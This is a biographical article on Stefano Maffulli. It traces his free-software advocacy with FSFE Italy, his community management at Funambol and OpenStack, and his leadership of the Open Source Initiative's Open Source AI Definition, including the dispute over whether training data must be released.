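# Stefano Maffulli: from free-software advocacy in Italy to the Open Source Initiative

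## Free-software advocacy in Italy, 2001 to 2007

Stefano Maffulli is an Italian advocate of free and open-source software, which anyone may use, inspect, change and share. He is best known for his part in the Open Source AI Definition, the criteria that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, published in October 2024 for deciding which AI systems count as open source. He led that work as OSI's first executive director, a post he held from September 2021 to October 2025, according to FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026). His public career began at Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which promoted much the same software for rather different reasons.

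### Free software and open source

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and edit. A vendor of proprietary software usually ships only the machine-readable version and uses copyright to forbid copying and changes. A free-software licence instead grants every recipient four freedoms: to use the program for any purpose, to study how it works, to change it, and to share copies with or without the changes. "Free" here means liberty, and a free program may still cost money. On its website, FSFE connects these rights with freedom of speech, freedom of the press and privacy. In Maffulli's time, it closed its press releases with the related argument that access to software determines who can take part in a digital society.

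"Open source" is a newer term than "free software". OSI, founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves the licences that meet it, nearly all of which are also free-software licences. The two camps justify these licences differently. OSI describes its mission as educating people about the benefits of open source and building bridges between the groups with a stake in it (Open Source Initiative, 2021). Open-source advocates usually cite better code, lower costs and easier collaboration. FSFE objects even to proprietary software that works well, because its users depend on whoever owns it. The two camps can therefore agree on every licence and still disagree about whether a school should accept a gift of good proprietary software, one of the first questions on which Maffulli took a public stand.

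### Italian Chancellor

Maffulli became involved in free software while studying architecture in Florence. A speaker biography on Sched, a site for conference programmes, also lists an early job as pre-sales engineer and product manager at MadeInLinux, an Italian distribution of the free operating system GNU/Linux. In February 2002 FSFE's president, Georg Greve, announced that its Italian associate, the Associazione Software Libero, had proposed Maffulli as Italian Chancellor, the foundation's title for its representative in the country. Christopher Gabriel was to be his deputy. FSFE's general assembly still had to confirm both men. Greve said their first task was to set up an Italian chapter, which was already under way.

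According to the biography OSI issued when it hired him, Maffulli "co-founded and led" FSFE's Italian chapter from 2001 to 2007. Greve's message supports the co-founding but puts the chapter's beginnings in early 2002, a difference of months. The earlier date most likely comes from Maffulli's resignation letter, or something like it. In that letter, *The end of a phase*, Maffulli (2007) wrote that he had contributed to FSFE's growth since 2001, the year it was founded. He could have done so as a volunteer before he held any office. FSFE's releases variously called him coordinator, president of the Italian section, Chancellor or Italian representative, apparently for the same job.

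### Schools, Unix and patents

Much of the job was public argument. In February 2004 Microsoft was offering free copies of its software to primary and secondary schools that had received donated computers. FSFE's release *Informatica e scuola* compared the offer to a feudal lord's "little gift to the vassal". Maffulli said that teachers who used proprietary software in class were inciting pupils to antisocial behaviour and creating a cultural dependence that would be hard to root out. The release cited an essay by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, who considers sharing a program with a neighbour a social good that proprietary licences prohibit. It also argued that schools could spend what they saved on licences on technicians or teaching materials, and that pupils could open up a program to see how it worked. It gave no evidence of how proprietary software had affected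 pupils.

The same month he commented on the lawsuits of the SCO Group, an American company which claimed that Linux, the core of the GNU/Linux system, infringed its rights in the older Unix system. SCO had been selling licences to Linux users on that basis, and then sued the software company Novell over who owned the Unix rights. Maffulli thought the new suit showed that SCO was unsure of its own position, and he declared the licence sales finished. His colleague Werner Koch, FSFE's secretary, made the better legal argument that neither company could charge Linux users for permission they already had, whoever won in court. Both had distributed Linux under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets every recipient use, copy, change and redistribute the program on the same terms.

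He spent longer on software patents. A patent is a temporary monopoly on an invention, and the European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs as such from patentability. The European Patent Office had been granting software patents anyway, which FSFE considered illegal. FSFE's *Anche le corporation nella trappola dei brevetti*, from October 2003, used as an example a patent on downloading audio from a network to a storage medium or portable device. The holder, E-Data, was suing Microsoft's German subsidiary, among others. Maffulli said that the patent office had granted a monopoly in return for a trivial idea, hardly different from the old internet method of transferring files, and guessed that Apple would be the next target. FSFE had found no sign in E-Data's published accounts that the company spent capital on anything except protecting its patents. Maffulli concluded from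 this that the patent did nothing for technical progress and little for employment.

The European Union was meanwhile debating a directive that would have settled whether software could be patented. On 24 September 2003 the European Parliament passed it by 364 votes to 153, with 33 abstentions, after adding amendments that narrowed what could be patented. Maffulli credited the result to the free-software community's years of work informing its representatives. According to FSFE's *Software Patents in Europe*, the Council, where the national governments sit, replaced Parliament's text in May 2004 with one close to the original proposal, and Parliament rejected the directive on 6 July 2005 with 648 of 680 votes.

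In *it's a victory!* (2005) Maffulli admitted that everybody had preferred an amended directive to none. Rejection left the Patent Office free to carry on as before. He was pleased with the "army of loosely coupled people", volunteers who had made sure that members of Parliament knew what they were voting on. He named several, including one who had left hospital early to meet Italian members in Brussels, and wrote that the most important result was the credibility FSFE and its allies had gained. Maffulli wrote of people "fighting for freedom", while OSI welcomed the vote on more practical grounds. In *European rejection of software patents is a victory for open source*, Raymond (2005) allowed that a healthy patent system might in theory reward innovators, but objected that the American kind had serious flaws in practice.

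### The Fellowship

The patent campaign had used up most of FSFE's capacity, so FSFE launched the Fellowship, a paid membership programme, in early 2005 at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels. "We need more shoulders to support the work", Maffulli said at the launch. He became the programme's coordinator and later listed its creation among his contributions. FSFE's *Join the Fellowship and protect your freedom!* set the fee at 120 euros a year, or 60 at the reduced rate. Members received a blog and forum account, an email address at the foundation's domain, and a smartcard for encrypting and signing their mail.

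FSFE's *FSF Europe Newsletter* (2005) reported that by May 2005 the fees were supporting a full-time advocate in Brussels, Ciaran O'Riordan. In a February 2006 blog post, published shortly before *throwing stones* (2006), Maffulli counted about 600 members, some hundred of them in Italy, and said the fees also paid for a press officer. Membership was close to the first-year forecast, though even at the full rate 600 members would bring in only 72,000 euros a year. He thought the members mattered more than their money. FSFE had institutional duties, and its agreements with the American Free Software Foundation limited how fast its team could grow, so it had to turn down many requests for help. But Fellows could organise their own projects under its name.

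### Microsoft's formats and protocols

Two of the longest disputes of these years concerned interoperability, the ability of one company's programs to work with another's. The first was over OOXML, the format in which Microsoft Office stores documents. A rival format, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), was already on its way to becoming an international standard, and the state of Massachusetts had chosen it for its own records. In November 2005 Microsoft announced that it would hand its format's specification to ECMA, a private standards body. Maffulli called this a "perfect non-news story". In his reading of the terms, competing programs still could not use the specification, and anyone who tried faced a risk from Microsoft's patents, though he added that he was waiting for someone to prove him wrong.

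A month later Maffulli raised his most concrete objection, asking which version would be official if a government published the same document in two formats and the contents differed. Microsoft's lobbyists often said that the market should decide, and he pointed out that Massachusetts was a customer in that market and had decided. In May 2007 he posted a photograph of the printed OOXML specification, which he thought was long enough to prove that nobody else could implement it. FSFE and its allies did not prevail. Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML* recounts that OOXML became a standard alongside ODF and that the argument over whether others can implement it has continued.

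The other dispute was the European Union's antitrust case against Microsoft. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding technical information that competitors' servers needed to work with Windows, and fined it 497 million euros. The information was very important to Samba, a free program that lets GNU/Linux and Unix machines share files and printers with Windows computers. According to *The MS anti-trust, FSFE, and Samba* (2007), FSFE argued that Samba was the only competitor left, so any terms that excluded it would make the disclosure useless.

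Microsoft's first terms let projects such as Samba use the information but barred them from releasing the result as free software. Microsoft also asked for a royalty per user. In FSFE's *Microsoft seeking to bypass decisions of European Court* (2005), Maffulli explained that the royalty could not work because anyone may copy free software, so nobody knows how many users there are. He said that only a single payment would be acceptable.

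On 17 September 2007 the European Court of First Instance upheld almost all of the Commission's decision, as WilmerHale's *European Court of First Instance Upholds Microsoft Decision* reported. Maffulli played a modest part in the result. He counted himself only among the "others" who had continued work that Peter Gerwinski began, and a colleague's post, *FSFE’s antitrust victory with Samba*, attributes FSFE's part mostly to Greve and the lawyer Carlo Piana.

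### Laws, buyers and moral principles

His blog shows more fully than the press releases what he thought free software was for. In February 2006 he defined a free-software business as a company that every day accepts a social responsibility for freedom in the digital age, and he put ethics before technical excellence. He repeated this in May 2007, shortly before *Free Software Business meetings and other events in Rome* (2007), and conceded that ethics is hard to measure. He was relaxed about means. In June he praised the GNU Lesser GPL, a licence with weaker sharing requirements than the GPL, as a tactical weapon for companies. He also disliked quarrels over vocabulary. In December 2006, a few weeks before *Living a Second Life?* (2007), he was looking for a name for truly open standards and avoided "free standard" because the "open is not free" debate had already bored him to death.

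On 13 July 2007 Maffulli wrote about public purchasing. The lower house of the Italian parliament had begun to offer GNU/Linux to members and staff who asked for it, and he was impressed that the technical helpdesk had prepared to support it. He wrote that free software "shouldn't need laws that mandate it". He saw a greater need for heads of IT in public administrations to learn how to acquire it, because calls for tender often contained conditions that excluded free software. The Associazione Software Libero had fought one such case and won. He also wanted credible lobbyists and think tanks to support officials who made the change, since events in Massachusetts had shown how much pressure they would face. This fits his earlier defence of Massachusetts as a customer making a choice, because a mandate adds little if public buyers can choose freely and know how to do so.

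Later that month he sided with Eben Moglen, a lawyer for the Free Software Foundation, who had told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the open-source camp was wasting time it should have spent on principle. On 4 September he found an unexpected ally in Eric Raymond, a co-founder of OSI. Raymond had written that OSI would judge Microsoft's licences strictly on their merits, but Microsoft's conduct over OOXML had so disgusted him that he was almost ready to recommend rejecting them even if they met the Open Source Definition. Maffulli agreed. He did not care whether the licences technically granted the four freedoms while Microsoft behaved like "a bully in the school backyard". He wished Raymond would recognize that OSI was therefore "about moral principles as much as FSFs are" and had no reason to be ashamed of it.

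This is a weak reading of OSI, because it rests on one angry man's temptation to depart from a policy that he said still stood. It also ignores that a body that approves licences according to who submits them no longer has a definition that everyone can apply in advance. But the post does show that Maffulli, while still an officer of FSFE, already saw the two organisations as working for the same moral cause.

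### The resignation

Two weeks later, on 18 September 2007, the day after the antitrust judgment, he published his letter of resignation as Italian Chancellor and Fellowship coordinator. He wrote that FSFE had taken a direction he could no longer support and that would eventually make it "irrelevant in the community, if not defunct". In June he and other team members had drawn up a proposal to reorganise the foundation, but it "fell on deaf ears". He had since come to believe that others were working to make his resignation necessary.

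The quarrel had been visible since April, when FSFE turned down an Italian campaigner's request for some 2,000 euros for work against OOXML. Maffulli saw the request as a plea for leadership as well as money. Greve replied that leading a worldwide campaign on open standards could occupy five people full time. He added that Maffulli had declined to represent FSFE at the Italian standards body and had reported that no volunteers were available (Greve 2007, *Structure of FSFE*). Maffulli also cited three offices to manage, EU projects heavy with paperwork, server crashes and the departure of the head of office as signs of strain. In a further message, Greve attributed these to rapid growth and said that most were solved or nearly so (Greve 2007, *Structure of FSFE*). On 30 April Maffulli answered that the foundation was "underperforming and missing trains" and that denying it would not help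 (Maffulli 2007, *Structure of FSFE*).

FSFE did not mention his departure in its October and November 2007 newsletters, but one of its officers, Koch, answered him publicly the day after he resigned. In *Ending a cycle*, Koch (2007) wrote that he too had supported the June proposal. The general assembly had discussed it and voted, nine to none, to make community participation in the foundation's activities and governance a priority, with changes to its constitution if necessary. The executive board circulated a new draft on 28 August and asked for comments. Maffulli, by then a full-time employee, never replied, and according to Koch, colleagues at the European level had not heard from him for several weeks before he resigned.

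"Deaf ears" looks too strong, since Koch did not oppose the reform and quoted the minutes. Holiday does not explain the silence, because Maffulli was back at work by 22 August, according to his blog. Still, a unanimous vote for more participation does not commit anyone to a particular change, and Koch did not address the charge that people in FSFE wanted Maffulli gone. The proposal stayed internal, so there is no way to judge how much of it survived in the August draft. In his letter, Maffulli said he would go on promoting free software "within other organizations and in other ways".

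## Community work at Funambol, OpenStack and other companies, 2007 to 2021

Four months after resigning from FSFE, Maffulli became community manager at Funambol, a company that made software for synchronising mobile phones. A community manager recruits outside contributors, helps them get their work accepted and represents them inside the organisation. A company that gives away its code needs someone in this role because outsiders will test and improve the software only if they can find their way around the project and get answers to their questions.

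The blogger Roberto Galoppini, a friend of Maffulli's who wrote about open-source business, had a small part in the hiring. Funambol's chief executive, Fabrizio Capobianco, had told him in Rome that the company was looking for a community manager. According to Galoppini, in *Open Source Jobs*, Maffulli rang a couple of days later to ask for Capobianco's email address. The company was already considering other candidates, but its head of marketing liked Maffulli's mix of architecture, technology and a forthcoming MBA. Maffulli liked Funambol's hacker culture and wanted to learn the financial and marketing management that his earlier jobs had lacked. Maffulli (2008), in *Funambol / News*, announced his own arrival in the third person on 21 January 2008 and said he had started "a few days ago", which puts his start in mid-January.

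### Honest dual licensing

Funambol's software synchronized a phone's contacts and calendar with those on a computer, and delivered email to the phone as it arrived. Its headquarters were in Silicon Valley and its core developers were in Pavia. In an interview with Galoppini in *Italian Open Source projects*, Capobianco said Funambol needed outsiders in every country to try the software on their own phones. He explained that new phones came out every quarter, the same phone behaved differently from one country or operator to the next, and nobody could automate the tests.

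The company paid for this with two editions of the program. The Community Edition was free software for businesses that wanted to put staff email and calendars on phones. Their IT departments contributed improvements, as did firms that built products or services on it. The Carrier Edition, for mobile operators, had extra features and a commercial licence, and some of its revenue went to contributors as cash rewards. Capobianco called this "honest dual licensing" and saw "no tension with the community". He said Funambol did not press its free users to upgrade because it sold to different customers, who would rather pay than share their code.

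Maffulli had recommended this interview on his blog in January 2007, while he was still an officer of FSFE. He told his readers that everything was available as free software and that the two editions shared a code base. This overstated what was free, since Capobianco had just described features that came only under the commercial licence. The model also depends on the company having more rights than other users. According to a talk reported by the news site LWN, anyone can use the freedoms that the GPL grants, but only the copyright holder can sell the same code on proprietary terms. To sell other people's contributions this way, the company needs the contributors to sign over their copyright or grant it a broad licence.

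Funambol's main product ran on servers, which created a further difficulty. The GPL requires anyone who distributes copies of a modified program to provide the source code too. An operator that only runs the program on its own machines distributes no copies, so it can keep its changes private even if millions of people use the service. Programmers called this the "ASP loophole", after application service providers, the firms that rented out software this way. In August 2006 Capobianco drafted the Honest Public License, a version of the GPL that would close the loophole, and Funambol invited comments for 30 days.

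The Free Software Foundation closed the gap in November 2007 with version 3 of the GNU Affero GPL (AGPL). Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source. Capobianco said that open source needed such a licence to thrive in the age of software as a service, as Linux Today's *Funambol's CEO Sees AGPL as Essential for FOSS in Cloud Computing's Future* reported. In March 2008 Maffulli announced that Funambol and Scalix had released a connector between their products under the AGPL. The licence was good for users' freedom, and it also helped the sales of businesses like Funambol, because an operator that wanted to keep its changes secret had to buy a commercial licence.

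### Bounties and phone testing

Funambol had two reward programmes before Maffulli arrived. Code Sniper, launched in September 2006, paid bounties for add-ons that users had asked for in surveys, and Phone Sniper paid people to test phones. Improving both was among his first tasks. By the end of January 2008 he was advertising $3,000 and a free phone for a developer to write a plug-in that would make Funambol work on phones running the Qtopia system. In March he posted several more bounties, including one for a program to copy friends' pictures from social networks into a phone's address book. A developer named Alfredo Morresi later wrote such a program, AvatarGrabber, under Code Sniper.

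The bounties did not attract enough people, and many were still unclaimed in May 2008, when Maffulli opened a new site for the project's code, documentation and discussions. He told Galoppini, in *Open Source Mobile*, that the main obstacle to newcomers was the mass of material the project had accumulated, which looked "like a big knot".

In April 2009 Funambol (2009) announced that community testing had grown by 2,000% in three months, downloads by 34% and active servers by 42%. It reported more than three million total downloads by 50,000 developers. These figures come from a company press release, and the 2,000% increase is the least informative because Funambol did not say how much testing there had been before. Maffulli attributed the growth to the recession and to open standards. "Nobody wants to be locked into an expensive proprietary sync service", he said. In Italy he had argued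 that dependence on proprietary software harmed schoolchildren, but now he presented avoiding it as a way to save money. He still used some of his earlier language, praising contributors in another Funambol release the next month for working together "to benefit the common good".

That October Maffulli had to tell the community that new users of myFUNAMBOL, the company's free web service, would lose access after 90 days, with no option to pay for more. Existing users would keep it. Galoppini quotes his message in *How Funambol Walks the Commercial Open Source Rope*. The community's interests conflicted with the company's sales because myFUNAMBOL, which Funambol ran to demonstrate its Carrier Edition, was newer and better than the services that operators had built on Funambol's software and were charging for. The company had also considered closing the service or removing features, but it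 wanted to test and show its best work there.

Maffulli could lift the limit for anyone who contributed code, found bugs, tested phones or answered questions in the forums. He did not pretend that the limit was for the users' benefit. He wrote that the decision "was not easy" and compared it to leaning in an unwelcome direction to stay on a tightrope, which the company's name refers to. The episode also counts against Capobianco's claim that the model caused no tension. Although free users and paying operators were different groups, a good free service still competed with what the operators sold.

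### Twitter and FreedomBox

Maffulli was still at Funambol in April 2010, when Funambol (2010) quoted him on a favourable rating from Galoppini's evaluation method. His next known employer was Twitter, which had launched its Italian version in December 2009 (VareseNews, 2009). A later conference biography, Sched's *Stefano Maffuli*, credits him with leading Twitter's expansion in Italy and "recruiting TV stars and astronauts to tweet", but gives no dates.

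He then worked for the FreedomBox Foundation. Eben Moglen, the lawyer Maffulli had sided with in 2007, founded it in 2011 to support free software for personal servers at home. The evidence for this job is a single line in Pipes's (2011) message, *Please welcome OpenStack's new community manager, Stefano Maffulli*, which names the foundation as his most recent employer but does not say what he did there.

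### OpenStack

OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud data centre. It pools the computers, storage and network connections so that customers can rent as much of each as they need. The hosting company Rackspace and the American space agency NASA launched it in 2010, and many of the companies that joined them sold competing products. Maffulli took over as community manager in August 2011. In OpenStack's *Evolving Roles, Welcome Stefano Maffulli to the Community* (2011), his predecessor counted more than 100 companies and 1,300 members. The project was already growing very fast when he arrived, though it may have become the fastest-growing open-source project "under his watch", as biographies of Maffulli often say.

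Rackspace owned the OpenStack name and employed the project's community manager, which was awkward for its competitors. In October 2011 it announced that it would hand the trademark and copyrights to an independent foundation, according to eWeek's *Rackspace Spins Off OpenStack Cloud Computing Project to New Foundation* (2011). Maffulli moved to the foundation too, but the date is unclear. His member profile, OpenStack's *Stefano Maffulli*, lists him at Rackspace from 22 August 2011 to 3 September 2012 and at the foundation from 12 July 2013 to 14 June 2015. He seems to have kept working on OpenStack during the ten months between, because OpenStack Summit (2013) listed him as a speaker in April 2013, and his next employer, DreamHost (2015), credited him with nearly four years on the project, which fits only if there was no gap. He most likely changed employers in September 2012.

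In the same profile he wrote that OpenStack was to cloud computing what GNU was to desktop computers and servers. The comparison fits the project's ambition better than its licence, because most GNU programs carry the GPL, while OpenStack uses the Apache License, which lets any company put the code into a proprietary product. No company therefore had a special right to do this, as Funambol did. OpenStack has since argued that "open core", the practice of keeping some features for a paid edition, fails once a contributor offers a feature that the company wants to sell.

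Much of Maffulli's work was telling people in rival companies what the others were doing. From October 2011 until he left in June 2015, he published a weekly newsletter on user groups, events, technical plans and security problems. In May 2014, after contributors asked for a place to complain, he and a colleague each started a weekly office hour in an online chat channel (OpenStack, 2014).

The most ambitious of these tools was the Activity Board, which he presented in April 2013 with a co-founder of Bitergia, a Spanish company that analyses software development. It combined records from the bug tracker, code repository and code review system, and matched them with the foundation's list of members. OpenStack said anyone could use it to look up who was working on a feature, what a given company was contributing or who had recently joined. Part of the board relied on Confluence, a proprietary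 wiki, which the developers hoped to replace.

In the first quarter of 2015, Maffulli and Bitergia's Daniel Izquierdo Cortázar counted 556 active OpenStack contributors a month, the most up to then, according to Superuser's *OpenStack breaks a new record for active contributors*. Reviewers took five days on average to comment on a proposed change, down from more than seven. But changes to Nova, the component that runs customers' virtual machines, still took a very long time to be accepted.

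### Teaching newcomers

In March 2014 the foundation announced a free course, Upstream Training, to shorten that wait for newcomers. "Upstream" is the shared version of a program, to which each company sends its changes. A developer may fix a bug in an afternoon and then spend weeks finding out who has to approve the fix. OpenStack, which by then had more than 1,000 developers from 80 companies, attributed such delays to the variety of technical and social conventions in a project of that size.

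Twenty people took the first course, in Atlanta that May. Each chose a real bug or feature to work on, and they spent the first day learning the tools and submitting a first attempt. On the second day they extended a Lego town. Some played the town's rulers, some played newcomers who wanted to build there, and others played the newcomers' product managers. In a later version of the game, OpenStack advised instructors to have the rulers reject a few buildings early on, so that contributors learned to consult them before starting work. After the course, each student could have up to ten hours of individual online mentoring, until the project accepted their contribution.

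OpenStack declared the course "a big success" on the day the class ended, before the mentoring began, and gave no figures on how many contributions the project later accepted. The foundation repeated the course before later summits and was still running it in 2019. Loic Dachary, a free-software developer, led the first course and largely designed it, adapting it from his own Upstream University. OpenStack names Maffulli among the five people who led the trainings, and he taught at the second, in Paris. In *Overview of the contribution process*, slides he added that September, Maffulli (2014) told students to find out who was behind a project and to ask, "What's their incentive?"

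### The contributor agreement

The same concern for newcomers led to his clearest public statement on licensing in these years. OpenStack accepted code only from people who had signed a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract setting out the rights a contributor grants. In *Trivial contributions and CLAs*, sent to the project's legal mailing list on 22 April 2014, Maffulli (2014) described a tiny fix that was stuck because its author could not sign. He wrote that such cases were becoming more common and were "already a problem". They mostly affected operators, people who run clouds and only occasionally fix something, and the foundation was trying to attract more of them.

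Mark Radcliffe, a lawyer who defended the agreement, asked why they could not sign when IBM and HP had. Maffulli's colleague Tom Fifield answered that IBM and HP had lawyers on staff, but a small firm might have to pay one by the hour to approve a system administrator's side project. Radcliffe replied that copyright probably covered even trivial code, so OpenStack needed a licence for it. He added that hundreds of companies had accepted the same text. Mark McLoughlin of Red Hat accepted the need for a licence but could not see why the Apache License was not enough. Radcliffe pointed out that the foundation's bylaws required the agreement.

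McLoughlin had the stronger argument, and the project eventually accepted it. In 2014, OpenStack's technical committee asked the foundation's board to replace the agreement with the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement in which contributors confirm that they have the right to submit their code. The board found this feasible only in 2025, according to OpenStack's *Replace CLA with DCO for all contributions* (2025). The OpenInfra Foundation's *Transition from CLA to DCO* dates the change to 1 July that year. Maffulli had left ten years earlier. He had reported the problem and asked what could be done if the process was hard to change, but he had not proposed the certificate in that message.

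### DreamHost, Scality and Stackwatch

In June 2015 Maffulli joined DreamHost, a web-hosting company, as director of cloud marketing and community. He worked to attract developers to its cloud services, including DreamCompute, which ran on OpenStack. He later became director of community at Scality, which makes data-storage software, according to Dataversity's *Stefano Maffulli*. By 2019 he was senior director there, promoting Zenko, an open-source program for managing data across several companies' clouds. The Org's *Stefano Maffulli*, a directory entry, lists him as head of marketing at Stackwatch, apparently his last job before OSI hired him in 2021.

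## Leading the Open Source Initiative and defining open-source AI, 2021 to 2024

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced Maffulli as its first executive director on 8 September 2021. The board had begun turning OSI into a professionally managed organisation in 2020, and Deb Nicholson ran it as interim general manager while a committee looked for a permanent head. Joshua Simmons, who led the board, hoped that paid management would make OSI a "more responsive advocate for open source". OSI said in the same announcement that a chair of the board would replace its president. The board would set policy and Maffulli would run the organisation. Two years later, in *A personal letter from Catharina Maracke, Chair of the Open Source Initiative*, the departing chair credited him with "full responsibility for operational implementation" (Maracke, 2023).

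When he was appointed in 2021, Maffulli warned that "the zombies of shared source, limited-use and proprietary software" were climbing out of their graves. Shared source was Microsoft's name for code that outsiders could read on Microsoft's terms, and limited-use licences forbid certain uses. So he was worried about companies stretching the term "open source" to cover restrictive licences. He mentioned AI only in a list of new opportunities, along with mobile devices, cloud computing and blockchain.

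### GitHub Copilot and the meaning of source code

Maffulli later named GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, as the bigger challenge. It led him to ask what "source code" means when nobody has programmed a system in the traditional way. GitHub (2021) launched the preview on 29 June, ten weeks before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced his appointment. His farewell post for OSI, *Keep changing*, mistakenly dates the announcement of Copilot to October 2021, just after he took the job.

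Developers train a model such as the one behind Copilot on examples, called training data, which in Copilot's case included a great deal of public source code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. No programmer chooses the weights one by one, and reading them does not reveal why the model behaves as it does. The Open Source Definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For a trained model, that could mean the weights, the code that produced them, the training data or all three.

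### The Deep Dive and the deadline

OSI first took up the question in 2022 with Deep Dive: AI, a series of discussions funded by its members and sponsors. Maffulli introduced its podcast in July, and OSI's *What does AI have in common with Open Source?* quotes him as saying that AI was "changing the boundary between data and software". Six podcast episodes with experts and four panels led to a report in early 2023, which concluded that software licensing alone could not deal with AI systems.

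OSI then proposed to draft a definition during 2024 and finish it in 2025, using a public consultation like the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. According to OSI's account, all its partners thought this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning, or that European regulators would define it without consulting the community. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required examples of existing systems that met the definition, and support from people who build, deploy and use AI and from people affected by AI decisions.

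In September 2023 OSI held 18 webinars with 37 speakers. Maffulli told BigDATAwire (2023) that models trained on material scraped from the web had probably already gone beyond what copyright law could cover. That autumn OSI hired Do Big Good, a firm that organises "co-design", in which the people who will use a document help write it. Participants in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms of free software to AI. Maffulli ran the Addis Ababa workshop with Nicole Martinelli. Some people objected that in-person meetings excluded those who could not travel, so most of the work moved online in 2024. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for outreach to other parts of the world, including Africa.

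### Working groups and drafts

In February 2024 four groups of volunteers examined the language models Llama 2 (from Meta), BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer-vision library OpenCV. They voted on which components a user needs in order to use, study, modify and share each system. OSI compared each component's total votes with the average, μ. A component with more than 2μ votes counted as required, one between 1.5μ and 2μ as likely required, one between 0.5μ and μ as likely not required, and one below 0.5μ as not required, according to OSI's *How was Open Source AI defined?*. This method ranks components against each other, so it cannot show whether volunteers thought a particular one necessary. If every component had received every possible vote, all would have scored exactly μ and none would have counted as required.

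Training datasets were ranked as "maybe required". OSI left them off the mandatory list and later said it had drawn the line there arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that did not require them would still exclude models such as Llama. It has also defended the result by saying that volunteers considered the code for training and data processing more important than the data. The ranking supports that, but the volunteers did not choose the cut-off.

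The drafts changed most on this point. Version 0.0.7, from April, called for "data transparency". In May, version 0.0.8 introduced "data information", meaning enough detail for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 dropped those last words and required a complete description of the data, with lists of the data others could download or buy. In the Open Source Initiative's (2024) press release, Mozilla's head of AI strategy, Ayah Bdeir, still quoted the old wording when she praised the definition.

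Volunteers also tested 13 systems against versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition. Most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, while BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different licences. OSI called the results a learning exercise, not certifications. Not all the reviewers were independent, since three of Pythia's four worked at EleutherAI, which made it. OSI had at first listed Falcon among the models with too little data information to pass under any licence, so it was evidently hard to say how much information was enough.

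On 10 and 11 October Maffulli joined 17 other experts at a workshop in Paris on how to share and regulate training data. OSI released version 1.0 of the definition on 28 October at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, without waiting for the experts' recommendations. Carlo Piana, the board's chair and the lawyer from FSFE's Microsoft case, said that the leadership and staff had "followed our directives faithfully". The board had set the terms, Do Big Good had managed the drafting from late 2023, and more than 50 volunteers had done the analysis and testing. Maffulli directed OSI's staff, took part in workshops and presented the work at conferences. OSI's account does not attribute any of the wording to him personally.

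### What version 1.0 requires

The definition grants the freedoms to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. To make them usable, the Open Source Initiative requires three things of a machine-learning system:

- **Code:** the complete source code used to train and run the system, including any code that filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms that OSI has approved. OSI speaks of "terms" because courts have not settled whether anyone can own copyright in weights.
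- **Data information:** a complete description of all the training data, covering where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. It must list all public data and all data available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get them.

Suppose a company publishes a language model's weights under the Apache License, which lets anyone download, adapt and sell them, but says only that it trained the model on "text from the internet". The weights meet the requirement for parameters. The model does not meet the requirement for data information, because outsiders don't know which sites the company used or what it filtered out, and so cannot build an equivalent. If the company keeps its training and filtering programs private, the model also fails the code requirement. The company could not call the weights alone open source either, because the definition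 requires the same code and data information for "Open Source weights". To qualify, the company would have to publish the code, the full description of the training data and the required lists, but it could withhold data it had no right to share.

### The dispute over training data

Bruce Perens, who co-founded OSI and wrote the original Open Source Definition, thought the new definition was a mistake. He told Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that training data are an AI system's source code and that OSI should have explained how to apply the old definition to them. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, agreed that training data are source code, because they are how a neural network "gets programmed". A user who has the data can look for biased examples, private details or copied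 text, remove them and retrain the model, rather than having to trust whoever wrote a description of the data.

OSI disputed the comparison with source code. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it accepted that training data matter for studying a model but said that practitioners do not necessarily need them to modify one. This is largely right about modification, because developers often adapt a model by training its published weights further on their own data. Maffulli thought that companies guarded the code for processing training data more closely than the data themselves. He told Davies (2024), in *What is open source AI?*, that the "real innovation" lay in this processing and that companies did not want to release the code, which version 1.0 of the definition requires.

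Under Maffulli, OSI also answered that developers often cannot lawfully share their data. An article on All Things Open points out that privacy law protects medical records, and that European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* used Pythia as its main example. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, an open dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile still appeared to be legal in Japan, so OSI asked whether Pythia would be open source only there if open-source AI had to come with its dataset. Some training methods, such as federated learning, never gather the data into one dataset.

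In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) imagined a model that detects bone cancer from X-rays its developer is not allowed to share. Given the code, a full account of the training and an anonymised sample, others could train a similar model on their own X-rays. OSI also pointed out that the text editor Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's proprietary libraries. The X-ray example works for a hospital with plenty of its own images, though the hospital would get a different model and still could not inspect the original data. The Emacs comparison is weaker because all of Emacs's own source code is public and only the platform beneath it is closed, whereas training data shape the model itself.

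The Free Software Foundation has a better answer to the medical case. It accepts that there can be moral reasons to withhold personal medical data and that using a system trained on that data may be "ethically excusable", but it would still not call the system free. A privacy law can justify a developer's secrecy without making the system any easier to study. OSI objected that requiring open data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Two weeks after the release, the French company Pleias published more than two trillion tokens (word fragments) of permissively licensed text, and AMD had already released a small language model with all its training details. So there was more open data than OSI had suggested, though these releases did not show that open data could support the most powerful models. All the systems that passed OSI's tests were language models, so the tests did not cover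 the medical case.

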